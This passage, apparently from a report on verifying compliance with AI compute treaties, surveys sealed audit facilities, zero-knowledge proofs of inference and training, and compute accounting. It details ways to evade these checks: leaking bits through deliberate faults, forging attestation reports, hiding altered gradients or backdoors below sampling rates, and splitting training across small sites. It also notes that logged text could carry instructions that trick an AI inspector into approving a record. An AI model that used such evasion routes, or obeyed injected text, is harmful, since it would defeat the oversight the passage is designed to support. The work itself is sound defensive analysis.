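The audit facility needs tighter sealing than the rest of the data center. Cankaya would tolerate a slow leak from the Prover's servers, because it would be too slow to support most secret AI work. But in the audit facility, the Verifier's programmable computers handle the Prover's weights and its customers' prompts, so even a few leaked bits could matter. Three racks are much easier to shield and guard than a whole data center, though.

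Cankaya cites two precedents from nuclear arms control, CIVET and TRIS, which measure radiation from a warhead behind a barrier and show inspectors only a yes or no. CIVET runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can check. Rerunning a language model is a far more complex task, so the AI version also needs executors and cross-checks.

### One request from prompt to verdict

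Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot to summarize a contract, and the answer is 120 tokens long. Each hash covers 150 packets, so the tap hashes the answer together with the first 30 tokens of another user's answer. Months later, the audit seed selects that hash.

1. The Verifier sends the number of the hash through the one-way link.
2. The Prover supplies the 150 packets, both users' prompts, and its notes on which packets belong to which answer. It adds the weights and the logged settings that an exact replay needs.
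3. Each of the three computers hashes the packets, compares the result with the hash in the log, and reassembles the two answers.
4. Each instructor sends the prompts and weights to its own executor, which generates the answers again. The instructor compares the new tokens with the logged ones.
5. Each computer checks that the model is on the approved list and that the lawyer's request was not a forbidden use.
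6. The computers compare verdicts. If all three agree that the record passes, the facility releases the hash as cleared.

The Verifier learns that one record passed. It does not see the contract, the summary, the weights or either user's name.

Checking an answer requires bringing the user's prompt into the facility, and sometimes many other users' prompts as well. Baker and colleagues note that in some mixture-of-experts models, the path a request takes through the network depends on the other requests in its batch. Reproducing one answer then requires replaying the whole batch. If each batch holds 50 requests, auditing a sample of 3,200 requests could bring prompts from up to 160,000 people into the facility.

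Step 5 is harder to automate than the others. Checking a model against a list is simple, but deciding whether a request amounts to fraud takes judgment. Cankaya expects AI inspectors to read the records, and cites a protocol called Agentic Witnessing in which the inspector can reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", which limits each reply to two bits. The logged text might also contain instructions meant to trick the inspector into approving it. Because the three computers must give identical verdicts, they would probably all have to run the same inspector model with exactly reproducible arithmetic.

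### What verdicts and faults give away

A check stops early if the Prover cannot supply matching data, if the replay gives a different result, or if the computers disagree. The first is an outright failure, and the other two lead to an investigation. Disagreement also gives the Verifier a way to steal information, because the facility then releases no verdict. The Verifier's computer cannot change the verdict alone, but the Verifier could program it to disagree whenever a prompt mentions, for example, a certain submarine. People outside would see only that no verdict had arrived, but they could infer that a prompt had mentioned the submarine. Cankaya counts each deliberate fault as one leaked bit. He wants the parties to agree in advance how many faults they will accept before they suspect cheating, but the draft does not set a number.

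The number of failed checks should be small, because the pattern of failures can also carry information. Ten failures among 3,200 checks can occur in about 2^95 different patterns, so in theory they could convey 95 bits. Thirty-three failures, or about 1 percent of the checks, could convey a 256-bit encryption key. That is far too little data to leak a terabyte of weights, but the key might unlock an encrypted copy that the Verifier had already stolen. Erasing the computers' memory after every check would help, since each failure could then reveal only something about the record being checked.

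Honest verdicts also leak information if the Verifier can run any test it likes. Tests that each check whether a particular bit of the weights is a 1 would reveal the model one bit at a time. The instructors can prevent this by accepting only programs that both sides have signed. But then the Prover sees every test before it runs, so the Verifier loses the advantage of secret tests.

### Replay in commercial trusted execution environments

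A trusted execution environment could do the same job without a special building. In one design Gloria Z describes, encrypted traffic passes through a gateway and the auditor picks packets at random. The Prover shows that each selected packet belongs to the committed log, then reruns the job in a protected virtual machine set up like the original. The auditor learns from the machine's signed report which program produced the result.

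Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Tencent already rent out protected virtual machines, so a regulator could start testing this now. AFTUNE, a system for checking fine-tuning, also replays work in a trusted execution environment. But this is harder with frontier models. Gloria Z notes that the published experiments on verifying data centers this way used a small model on an ordinary processor.

Baker and colleagues explain that a trusted execution environment can in principle hide the Verifier's tests from the Prover and the Prover's data from the Verifier. In the sealed facility, by contrast, the Prover's own computer has to run every test.

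However, both kinds of secrecy depend on the chip's manufacturer. A careful Prover would release the decryption key for its weights only after checking the machine's signed report. Anyone with the manufacturer's signing keys could forge that report, trick the Prover into sending the decryption key to an unprotected computer, and read the weights. They could also forge a "passed" result for the audit.

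It also matters who hosts the machine, because a Prover with physical access can attack the hardware to change the result, and a Verifier with physical access can attack it to extract the model. Even without breaking the encryption, an observer can see when the machine is busy and how it uses its memory. Gloria Z warns that matching this activity to the timing of known requests can identify users.

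Manufacturers fix flaws in these technologies, but they find many. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions, according to Baker and colleagues. A patch would not help a Prover whose weights someone had already copied. Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that existing chips were secure enough against well-resourced states. A company facing its own national regulator has less to fear, since it already trusts the same chips with its business.

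### Cost, guards and jobs at many sites

Cost is one objection to the sealed facility. Cankaya wants the whole monitoring system to cost less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. If each of the three racks held 72 chips, the facility would have 216, which is about 0.1 percent of the chips in a 200,000-chip data center but 4.3 percent at a site with 5,000. Shielding and guards would add to the cost.

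That facility would suit inference much better than training. The 405-billion-weight model in the earlier example took about six seconds per training step on 16,384 H100s. One rack of 72 H100s would need more than 20 minutes to replay a single step and about a month to replay 2,000. An audit of training would have to sample very short stretches or use a much larger facility, which would be harder to guard.

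Nobody has built the complete system, and Scher and Thiergart list mutually trusted data centers among the projects that must start early because they need years of research. But Cankaya says most of the parts are already on sale, except possibly the instructors. Researchers have built a prototype of a similar device, TrustGuard, which checks a processor's work before releasing its output. Its checking logic is 3,543 lines of hardware code, short enough that formally proving it correct looks feasible.

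Cankaya leaves many practical questions open, including how to install the rival computers securely, how to power them without leaking signals through the cables, and which device should feed in the data before the splitters copy it. An attacker could also build a replica of the facility and practice until an attack worked reliably. Cankaya replies that the attack would have to beat every layer of defense at once, on every attempt, without being noticed.

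The room also needs guards, who could be bribed. Baker and colleagues respond that a Prover already runs this risk with its own data center staff. Cankaya suggests inspection teams of people from diverse backgrounds who watch one another. The Verifier faces a different risk, because its computers sit in a building that the Prover controls. If the Prover cut their power or seized them, the Verifier would notice that the verdicts had stopped. To stay hidden, the Prover would have to take over the Verifier's computers and make them produce convincing verdicts.

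An audit facility can't check a data center that the Verifier doesn't know about. In a public comment on the draft, one reader objected that a government colluding with its companies could build such a data center in secret, so the parties would also need to track chips in a way they both trust.

A job spread over several sites is awkward to replay, even when every site is known. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run. Cankaya sees two ways to arrange the audits. A sealed facility at every site would keep confidential data in the building, but there would be more rooms to guard and more places where a leak could occur. A few shared facilities would mean fewer rooms to guard, but the Prover would have to send its weights and data to them securely. A third possibility is for each site's facility to replay only the local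 share of a training step and use hashes to confirm that the data one site sent match what another received. The weights and prompts could then stay on site, but each challenge would require several facilities to finish their checks and agree.

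## Zero-knowledge proofs about logged intermediate results

A sealed audit facility needs guards, shielding and computers from rival suppliers because someone has to replay the job there with the real weights and data. A zero-knowledge proof would make that replay unnecessary. The Prover would redo the work on its own chips and send the Verifier a file showing that the declared model and data produce the logged hashes. The Verifier could check the file on an ordinary computer without learning anything about the weights. Cryptographers have known how to make such proofs since the 1980s, but proofs about large AI models have required far too much computation.

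### What a proof guarantees

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists the properties needed in a proof of the Prover's claim that the model with a certain hash gave a certain answer. Completeness means that an honest Prover with a true claim can always produce a proof that the Verifier accepts. Soundness means that a Prover with limited computing power has only a negligible chance of getting a false claim accepted, however it departs from the rules. Zero knowledge means that the proof reveals nothing except that the claim is true. A practical proof should also be succinct, so that checking it takes far less work than repeating the calculation.

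### How a short proof covers a long calculation

The Prover first writes the calculation as equations over a finite field, typically whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, explain that additions and multiplications of this kind are enough to express any calculation. Together they form a circuit C, and the Prover shows that it knows a secret input w, called the witness, for which

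C(x, w) = y,

where x and y are public. For a neuron with two weights, the equations could be

m1 = w1 × x1
m2 = w2 × x2
y = m1 + m2.

Each equation is a constraint. The witness contains the weights and the two products, because the proof has to account for every intermediate value.

The Verifier does not check the constraints one by one. Most systems for large models use the sumcheck protocol, which Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe as reducing a claim about a sum of 2^n terms to n short rounds. Suppose the Prover has committed to four numbers, 1, 2, 3 and 5, and claims that they add up to 11. The numbers are the values of

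f(a, b) = 1 + 2a + b + ab

when a and b are each 0 or 1.

1. The Prover adds up the terms over b and sends the result, g(a) = 3 + 5a. The Verifier confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 3 + 8 = 11.
2. The Verifier picks a random value for a, say 4. Since g(4) = 23, the Prover now has to show that f(4, 0) + f(4, 1) = 23.
3. The Prover sends h(b) = 9 + 5b. The Verifier confirms that h(0) + h(1) = 9 + 14 = 23.
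4. The Verifier picks a random value for b, say 7, and has the Prover open its commitment at f(4, 7). The answer should equal h(7), which is 44.

A Prover that claimed a total of 12 would have to send a false line in the first step, such as 4 + 4a. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false line almost certainly differs from the true one at a value of a chosen at random from a huge range. The Prover would then have to defend another false claim, which would fail the check in the last step. Checking a sum of a billion terms this way takes 30 rounds.

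Each entry of a matrix product is a sum, so this method suits neural networks well. Functions such as exponentials are harder to write as additions and multiplications. For these, the two parties agree on a table of all valid input-output pairs, and the Prover shows that every pair it used is in the table. The Prover can take the random numbers from a hash of everything it has sent so far, which lets it produce the whole proof without waiting for the Verifier.

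### What proofs of AI computation cost

Proofs are slow to make because AI chips work best with 8- or 16-bit numbers, while numbers inside a proof take 31 to 256 bits. The witness is also much larger than the model. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one fine-tuning step of a seven-billion-weight model used about 2.9 terabytes of chip memory in total, and the work fitted on one card only because the software handled one layer at a time.

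Early systems were limited to small models or single steps. In 2023, zkDL could prove training steps for image networks with tens of millions of weights. In 2024, Kaizen took 882 seconds to prove each training step of a network with ten million weights, and zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove that a language model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens. In 2025, Baker and colleagues cited an estimate that proving a training run would take about 500,000 times as much computing as the run itself. At that rate, a proof for a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion.

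Proofs of inference became much cheaper in 2026. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved the computation through all 64 layers of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights for a 4,096-token text. This took 92.5 seconds on one graphics card and would cost about 6.4 cents at public rental prices. Across the models tested, a proof took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Each proof covers every generated token, the random seed and the point where the answer stops.

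Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, though. Each one reveals a little about the calculation, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights. At 3,200 proofs per audit, the total would pass 20,000 during the seventh audit. The proofs are also large, at 134.8 mebibytes for 4,096 tokens, and take about 19 seconds to check on one processor core.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system that hides the weights, and mentions checking compliance with AI pacing rules as a possible use. The developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion weights and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. Solberg reports that one H100 proves 1,024-token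 stretches at about 111 tokens a second, so it could prove 3,200 stretches in roughly eight hours.

However, a FlashProve proof covers less than a Sable proof. By default, it checks that one token is the most likely continuation of the 1,024 tokens before it. An optional setting checks every token of an answer against a looser standard. Neither setting checks random sampling, and a truncated answer passes as a shorter answer.

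Anthropic's developers used the proof checker Lean to confirm the protocol's mathematics, but only tested the programs that implement the protocol. A flaw in those programs could let a false claim pass verification even though the mathematics is correct.

Both systems require the operator to serve a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because rounding makes ordinary 16-bit results hard to express as field equations. Sable's version of the 32-billion-weight Qwen model had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3 percent of positions. For two newer Qwen models, standard benchmark scores changed by less than two percentage points. Many companies might accept that loss, but they would have to switch before logging starts, because neither system can prove existing records of ordinary 16-bit inference.

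Proving training still takes far more computation. VeriLoRA proves steps of low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Proving each step took two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. In a system by Liang and colleagues, the developer commits to a finished model, and the auditor then picks test passages and receives a proof of the model's error on them. Since the system does not prove training, the computation it requires does not depend on how long training took. The proof could support a rule about a model's abilities, but it does not show which data the developer used for training.

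| System | What one proof covers | Largest model tested | Time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Processing 2,048 tokens | 13 billion weights | 803 seconds | Yes |
| VeriLoRA | One low-rank fine-tuning step | 13 billion | About 250 seconds | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT | Error on 512 tokens chosen by an auditor | 13 billion | 131 seconds, added up from tests of separate operations | Yes |
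| Sable | A complete answer, up to 4,096 tokens in this test | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | One token after 1,024 others, by default | 400.7 billion, about 16 billion used per token | About 9 seconds each, in batches of 24 | Yes |

Another way to save time is to prove only part of each calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves a sample of a model's layers and reports one trial, on a model with 70 billion weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) drops most of the cryptography. The Prover commits to all the activations with a Merkle tree, then opens a few randomly chosen paths from the answer back to the input. For a model with seven billion weights, committing took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof. But opening the paths reveals some of the weights, and the method relies on the observation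 that different models produce clearly different activations.

### A training log designed for proofs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose verifying training by combining sampling with zero-knowledge proofs. The proofs would check the 16-bit arithmetic that the chips performed, so the developer would not have to train a whole-number version of the model.

Before training, the Prover publishes a commitment,

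h = H(H(specification), root of the data, root of the starting weights).

The specification lists every operation in a training step, along with the number formats, the order of additions, how the chips divide the work and the seed for shuffling the data. It stays secret, but the Verifier can infer the number of layers and the model's rough size.

During training, the chips hash six arrays of numbers in each layer at every step: the layer's input and output, and the queries, keys, values and result of attention. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would produce about 35 gigabytes of these numbers for every 2,048 tokens. An H100 should be able to hash that much in 0.3 to 0.45 seconds while it continues training. The Prover adds the resulting Merkle roots to a hash chain and keeps the arrays secret.

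A network tap separately hashes the traffic between servers. Using this record alongside the Prover's log makes it hard to hide forbidden data. Suppose the Prover trains on code for cyberattacks but declares harmless text. If it logs the real activations, every layer will pass its own check, but the input to the first layer won't match the declared text. If it logs activations calculated from the harmless text instead, they won't match the traffic that the tap recorded. In the first case, only the check on the first layer's input fails, so the Verifier should run that check for every step it samples.

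After both sides have frozen the log and drawn the audit seed, a challenge works as follows:

1. The Verifier names a step, an operation and some random positions in the operation's output.
2. The Prover loads the weights for that step and reruns the work on its own chips.
3. It passes the values at those positions, and the numbers needed to calculate them, to a zero-knowledge virtual machine. This is software that runs a program and produces a proof that the program ran correctly. The values are called private hints because the Verifier never sees them.
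4. The program checks each hint against the logged roots, then repeats the sampled operations according to the secret specification.
5. The Verifier receives the proof and checks that it refers to the right roots.

The rerun happens outside the proof, so the proof only has to cover the checks. Everyone can inspect the checking program, and the same program works for every model because each model's details are in the specification.

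The design needs two hash functions. Each use of SHA-256 takes about 7,500 constraints inside a proof, compared with 75 for Poseidon, which was designed for use in proofs. But Poseidon is far too slow for the tap, the hardware that hashes network traffic, so the tap would use SHA-256 and the chips would use Poseidon. For traffic, the proof also has to show that a number hashed by the chips appears at the right place in the packets hashed by the tap.

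### Checking one matrix product

A training step consists mostly of matrix products. Suppose a layer multiplies its input A by the weights W to get C, and the Verifier asks about the entry in row 2, column 5 of C.

1. The Prover supplies row 2 of A, which is (2, 1, 3), and shows that it belongs to the logged root of the layer's input.
2. It supplies column 5 of W, which is (4, 0, 5), and shows that it belongs to the root of the weights.
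3. The program calculates 2 × 4 + 1 × 0 + 3 × 5 = 23, adding in the declared order and rounding as the chip does.
4. The Prover supplies the logged entry of C, and the program confirms that it belongs to the root of the output and equals 23.

All four steps happen inside the proof, so the Verifier learns only that the entry is right.

Llama 3.1 405B computes each entry of the attention queries from a row and a column of 16,384 numbers each. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that each multiplication and addition takes about 90 constraints, because the program must split the numbers into sign, exponent and digits and reproduce the rounding. One entry therefore takes about 1.5 million constraints, and 4,605 entries take 6.8 billion. For 2,048 tokens, the output has 33.5 million entries, and checking them all would take about 50 trillion constraints.

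With exact arithmetic, the checker can test whether C = AW without recalculating C. It picks a random list of numbers r and tests whether A(Wr) = Cr, which takes far fewer multiplications. A wrong C almost always fails this test. With rounded numbers, however, the two sides add their terms in different orders, so a correct C fails as well. Whether a similar test can tolerate rounding is an open problem, and solving it could reduce the main computation in the proofs by a factor of 10 to 100.

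### What 4,605 samples can miss

As with sampled records, if a fraction f of the entries is wrong, k random samples all miss the wrong entries with probability (1 − f)^k. For f = 0.01 and k = 4,605, that is 0.99^4,605, or about 8 × 10^-21. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues round this to 10^-20 and use it to set their sample size. The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of wrong entries falls.

| Share of entries that are wrong | Chance that 4,605 samples miss them all |
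|---|---|
| 1% | 8 × 10^-21 |
| 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 95.5% |
| One entry in 33.5 million | 99.99% |

Restoring the 10^-20 guarantee for a deviation of 0.1 percent takes 46,052 samples and about ten times as much proving. An alteration's effects on later layers do not make it easier to find. Those layers calculate correctly from the altered number, so their entries pass and only the altered entries fail.

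The Verifier is more likely to catch alterations if it checks a whole step. Llama 3.1 405B has seven large weight matrices in each of its 126 layers. Sampling 4,605 entries from the gradient of each matrix covers about four million of roughly 405 billion values. If the Prover altered 100,000 of all the gradient values, spread evenly, the check would have about a 63 percent chance of finding at least one alteration. With 10,000 alterations, the chance would be about 10 percent. Nobody knows how few changes would be enough to plant a useful backdoor, and the researchers list this as an open question.

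The Verifier also has to sample a false step to catch it. If one of 100,000 steps is false, a random sample of 1,000 will miss it 99 percent of the time, however strong the proof for each sampled step is.

### The opening proof, step proofs and a running total

The design has three kinds of proof. The first, which the paper calls the genesis proof, shows that the declared procedure runs on the Prover's cluster. After the Prover publishes its commitment, the Verifier picks random examples from the committed data. The Prover runs one full training step on them from the committed starting weights, then proves that it used those examples and followed the specification. The Prover cannot prepare this step in advance because it does not know which examples the Verifier will pick.

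The prover answers the challenges with step proofs, during or after the run. These proofs can cover a single operation or a whole step, and hashes link the parts. The output root of one layer must equal the input root of the next, and each step's new weights must follow from the old weights and the gradients. The software can combine the proofs for all the layers into one file of about 200 kilobytes.

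| Challenge, for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B | Estimated proving time on 1,024 chips | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| One operation | 20 seconds | $12 |
| One layer, forward or backward | 1.8 minutes | $60 |
| Six layers in a row | 11 minutes | $360 |
| A whole step | 7 hours | $14,000 |

For a training run of 100,000 steps, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest 10,000 checks of single operations, 500 of layers, 100 of six-layer chains and 10 of whole steps. These checks would cost about $326,000, or 0.33 percent of a $100 million training budget.

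The total is low only because the Verifier asks for few proofs. The estimate for a whole step assumes 2,048 tokens, which one H100 could process in about 12 seconds at 40 percent of its top speed. Proving that work would take 1,024 chips seven hours, which is about two million times as much chip time as doing it.

Real steps are also much larger than the estimate assumes. If a run of this size had a million steps, each would process about 15.6 million tokens. Each entry of a weight gradient is a sum with one product per token, so checking one entry would take more than 7,000 times as long as in the estimate. To avoid this, the Prover would have to log gradients for small parts of each batch, so that the Verifier could sample among those too.

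The third kind of proof enforces limits that the Prover accepts before training. To enforce a compute cap, each step proof includes a running total,

F(t) = F(t − 1) + F_step(t), with F(t) ≤ F_max,

where F_step(t) is the number of operations that the specification implies for step t. Suppose the cap is 10^25 operations and each step takes 3.8 × 10^19. The total stays just below the cap at step 263,157, and the Prover cannot make a valid proof for the next step. The same method could enforce a ban on reinforcement learning or limit the share of training data that a public classifier flags.

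The running total is accurate only if the declared size of each step is accurate. A Prover might train a model with wider layers than it declared, but its committed weights would then have the wrong shape. Extra layers would make the logged gradients inconsistent with the specification. Since most steps go unproved, the Verifier would also need the tap to confirm that nobody ran extra steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that an audit checking only a compute cap would cost $15,000 to $25,000, because this kind of cheating tends to show up in many places.

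### What exists and what is still an estimate

Nobody has built the whole system. The overhead of making training deterministic is the only figure measured on a working language model, which had seven billion parameters.

| Figure | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1.6–8.2% more training time for determinism | Measured on eight H100s |
| 0.5–1.5% more for hashing | A target; an early routine added 1.6–3.3% and still needs tests in realistic training |
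| 2–10% total training overhead | The two figures above, applied to a model with 405 billion weights |
| About 90 constraints per multiplication and addition | Estimate, with a range of 50 to 150 |
| Proving times and costs | Estimates that assume a million constraints a second on each chip |
| 200-kilobyte proofs | Estimate |
| 36 months to a proof of concept | Estimate made in June 2026, which points to mid-2029 |

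The total overhead could reach 11.5 percent with the early hashing routine. Splitting each layer across several chips would add more, unless someone writes the special routine that the researchers propose.

The riskiest open problem is proving that backpropagation, the backward pass that calculates the gradients, was done correctly. No one has done this for a language model with the floating-point arithmetic that chips use. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a first test on a model with at least a million weights, which is tiny by current standards. They say they would have to redesign the protocol if the test revealed a fundamental obstacle.

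Linking the tap's record to the chips' record is another unsolved problem. The software that sends numbers between servers has no fixed layout for them, and some packets contain partial sums that don't appear in any logged array. Without a reliable translation between the two records, the Prover could log invented work.

The design also leaves out much of current frontier training. For a mixture-of-experts model, the Prover would also have to log and prove which parts of the network processed each token. For reinforcement learning, the proof would have to cover the model's attempts at each task and how they were scored. The researchers suggest starting with mathematics and coding tasks, where a fixed rule can score the answers. They have not yet extended the method to runs across several data centers.

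The taps miss traffic inside a server, so the only evidence of what its chips exchange is the Prover's own log. The researchers hope that protected areas on future AI chips could hash this traffic, but those on current chips lack the necessary access or speed.

### Proving only a sample of requests

The *IMMACULATE* system for checking inference is less ambitious. It works with ordinary 16-bit models and accepts that honest runs differ slightly. The provider has already committed to a full-precision reference version of its model and to the scores behind each token. An auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's, then asks the provider to prove a measurement about the answers.

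The reference model processes the same text and follows the provider's token choices. The proof gives the distance between the reference scores and the committed ones, and the auditor looks at the distances from many requests. Rounding by an honest provider produces small, stable distances. A substitute model that needs less compute shifts them upward, and lower precision spreads them out. The method can also handle mixture-of-experts models, because the reference model also follows the provider's choice of experts.

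Committing to the scores slows the service by about 1 percent, and the provider makes proofs only for the sampled requests. The number of requests the auditor needs is

N = log(η) / log(1 − α × d),

where α is the share of requests on which the provider cheats, d the share of cheats that the test recognizes, and η the acceptable chance of missing them all. The paper's example assumes that d is only 1 percent and that the provider cheats on 10 percent of requests. About 3,000 requests then give a 95 percent chance of detection. In tests, the distances reliably separated honest from dishonest service.

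*IMMACULATE* assumes a company that cheats to save money, so it leaves out any attack that takes extra computing. A state hiding a forbidden project might accept the extra computing. It might also cheat on far fewer requests, and if it cheated on only 0.1 percent of them, the same formula would call for about 300,000 audit requests. A more basic limitation is that the auditor tests only its own requests, so it learns nothing about what other users ask the model to do. To check how the model is used, the Verifier would have to apply the measurement to requests that the audit seed selects from the tap's log.

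### When a full proof is worth its cost

Scaramuzza and colleagues compare full zero-knowledge proofs with less computationally demanding methods, including sampling and trusted execution environments. They also built ZKMLOps, software that manages such proofs as a routine part of developing and running a model, and tested it with two proof systems on models up to the size of MobileNet v2, a small image classifier. Managing the proofs took a small, steady amount of time, which became a smaller share of the total as the models grew. Nearly all the time went to the proofs themselves.

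They conclude that full proofs are right for on-demand audits, when an auditor asks about a particular result and needs firm evidence without seeing the model or data. For a continuous stream of requests, methods like *IMMACULATE* use far less compute but give only statistical assurance.

After-the-fact checks of AI compute are audits on demand, and for inference the price of the proofs is no longer the main obstacle. At Sable's 6.4 cents each, 3,200 proofs would cost about $205, much less than guarding a sealed facility. But that price is for an open model in a whole-number version, and the proofs would gradually leak the weights of a secret model. FlashProve would protect the weights, but the Prover would still have to serve a whole-number version from the start, so a Prover that keeps its ordinary 16-bit models still needs the sealed facility.

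## What an accurate log cannot show

Every record in a log can pass its replay or proof even while the Prover trains a forbidden model on chips that the log leaves out. Baker and colleagues therefore give the Verifier two tasks: checking that the declared uses of AI compute are true and permitted, and ruling out large undeclared uses. They adapted this division from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which asks whether a state's declaration is correct and complete. Replays and zero-knowledge proofs test correctness. A sensible evader will cheat where the checks are weakest, so a perfect audit of declared jobs adds little if nobody looks for undeclared ones.

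### Counting chip-hours

An undeclared job on a declared chip takes time that the chip could have spent on declared work. In compute accounting, the Verifier adds up the hours that the chips were active, subtracts the hours that audited jobs explain, and asks whether the remainder is large enough for a violation. Baker and colleagues estimate the explained hours as

declared operations / (top speed per hour × utilization),

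where utilization is the share of a chip's top speed that the job achieves.

Suppose power meters show that 10,000 H100s were active for all of a 30-day month, and the declared jobs add up to 9 × 10^24 operations. An H100 can perform at most about 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour. The Verifier assumes 40 percent utilization, which gives about 1.44 × 10^18 operations per chip-hour.

| | Chip-hours |
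|---|---|
| Active during the month | 7,200,000 |
| Explained by declared jobs | 6,250,000 |
| Unexplained | 950,000 |

At the same utilization, 950,000 chip-hours are enough for about 1.4 × 10^24 operations. That would exceed the 10^24 limit in MIRI's proposed treaty, so the Verifier could not clear this data center.

The result depends heavily on the assumed utilization. If the Prover's engineers had really reached 50 percent, the declared jobs would have taken only 5 million chip-hours. The Prover would have had 2.2 million hours to spare, of which the calculation would have revealed fewer than half. If the Verifier assumes 50 percent to be safe, an honest Prover that ran declared jobs all month at 40 percent will appear to be missing about 1.4 million hours. Baker and colleagues propose assuming a high but achievable figure and helping the Prover reach it. They note that training commonly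 achieves around 50 percent, but utilization across all kinds of work ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent.

Measuring electricity use is another way to estimate how much the chips computed. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden computation a power reading could miss, as a percentage of the machine's declared capacity. On Nvidia A100s the figure was 116 percent in the worst case, so the reading alone ruled out nothing useful. It fell to 5.9 percent under the tightest restrictions, which included letting the Verifier rerun the declared work under the same operating conditions. Even at 5.9 percent of their full-speed capacity, 10,000 H100s would perform 10^24 operations in about 20 days.

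The pattern of the current a chip draws may reveal more than the total. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, built a monitor by fitting a model to the current a chip draws when it is idle or running permitted inference, then flagging anything that didn't fit. The monitor flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. A new disguise might work better than those five, so this finding is consistent with the weaker result for power totals. The monitor can also fail silently if the operator secretly trains a model while the Verifier is recording what permitted work looks like.

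A Verifier can also test directly whether a chip is idle. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes timed puzzles built from large matrix products, which fully occupy the chip's arithmetic units and memory. A chip that is secretly running other work should take longer to finish the puzzle. Like a memory wipe, the test interrupts paid work, so a Verifier would probably use it on only a sample of machines.

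Cankaya would compare the memory and computing power that the replayed jobs must have used with what the hardware could have delivered, but that work is unfinished. For now, compute accounting can probably expose a large secret run on declared chips, but not a small one that fits within the error in the utilization estimate.

### Chips and data centers that nobody declared

Compute accounting needs a complete list of chips. Scher and Thiergart would build the list by tracking chips through the supply chain, because few companies can make advanced chips and hidden data centers may be hard to find. Inspectors would count the chips in each declared data center and install cameras to check that the chips stay there.

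New chips would be easier to track than those already sold. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and only three make the fast memory they need, so inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered site. Of the world's existing 20.2 million frontier AI chips, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, and it attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. At 40 percent utilization, about 800 H100s could complete a run of 10^25 operations in a year, so a small gap in a registry could leave out enough chips for a violation.

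Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is either. Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers, which relies on permits, company documents and satellite images, covers only 15 percent of the chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check because permits and company statements are not reliable enough alone. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, and there are far more of those to rule out. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect finding hidden chips to be the first part of enforcement to fail as dangerous models need less compute.

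*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could hide an undersea cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, but only under demanding conditions. An underground site or an ordinary-looking industrial building would be easier to maintain than an underwater one. No single sensor would rule out an underwater site, so the paper recommends combining several. Baker and colleagues point out that such a project would also need specialized contractors, whose employees might report it.

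### Training spread over many small sites

Frontier developers put their chips in one place because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Newer training methods relax this requirement by having each site train its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine compressed summaries of what changed. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates how far a developer could get with sites small enough to escape registration under MIRI's proposal, which sets the limit at the computing power of 16 H100s.

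| Rule | Threshold in operations | Hardware cost of passing it with small sites | Ordinary run that would give an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's proposed ban | 10^24 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The last column shows how inefficient the method becomes. At the highest threshold, the evader would spend billions of dollars on a model that an ordinary data center could match with about a fifth of the operations. The estimates go well beyond what anyone has tried. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, and Rahman fitted the formulas to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model. The lower thresholds look more vulnerable because many companies could afford to evade them.

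Rahman recommends limiting the memory as well as the speed of unregistered clusters. For a run of 10^25 operations, this would raise the cost by about half and require roughly five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. More sites mean more purchases, more landlords and more staff who might talk. Rahman rates whistleblower programs highly against private evaders but not against states. A chip registry that also verifies locations would work somewhat better against states, though many chips already in use lack the features it needs.

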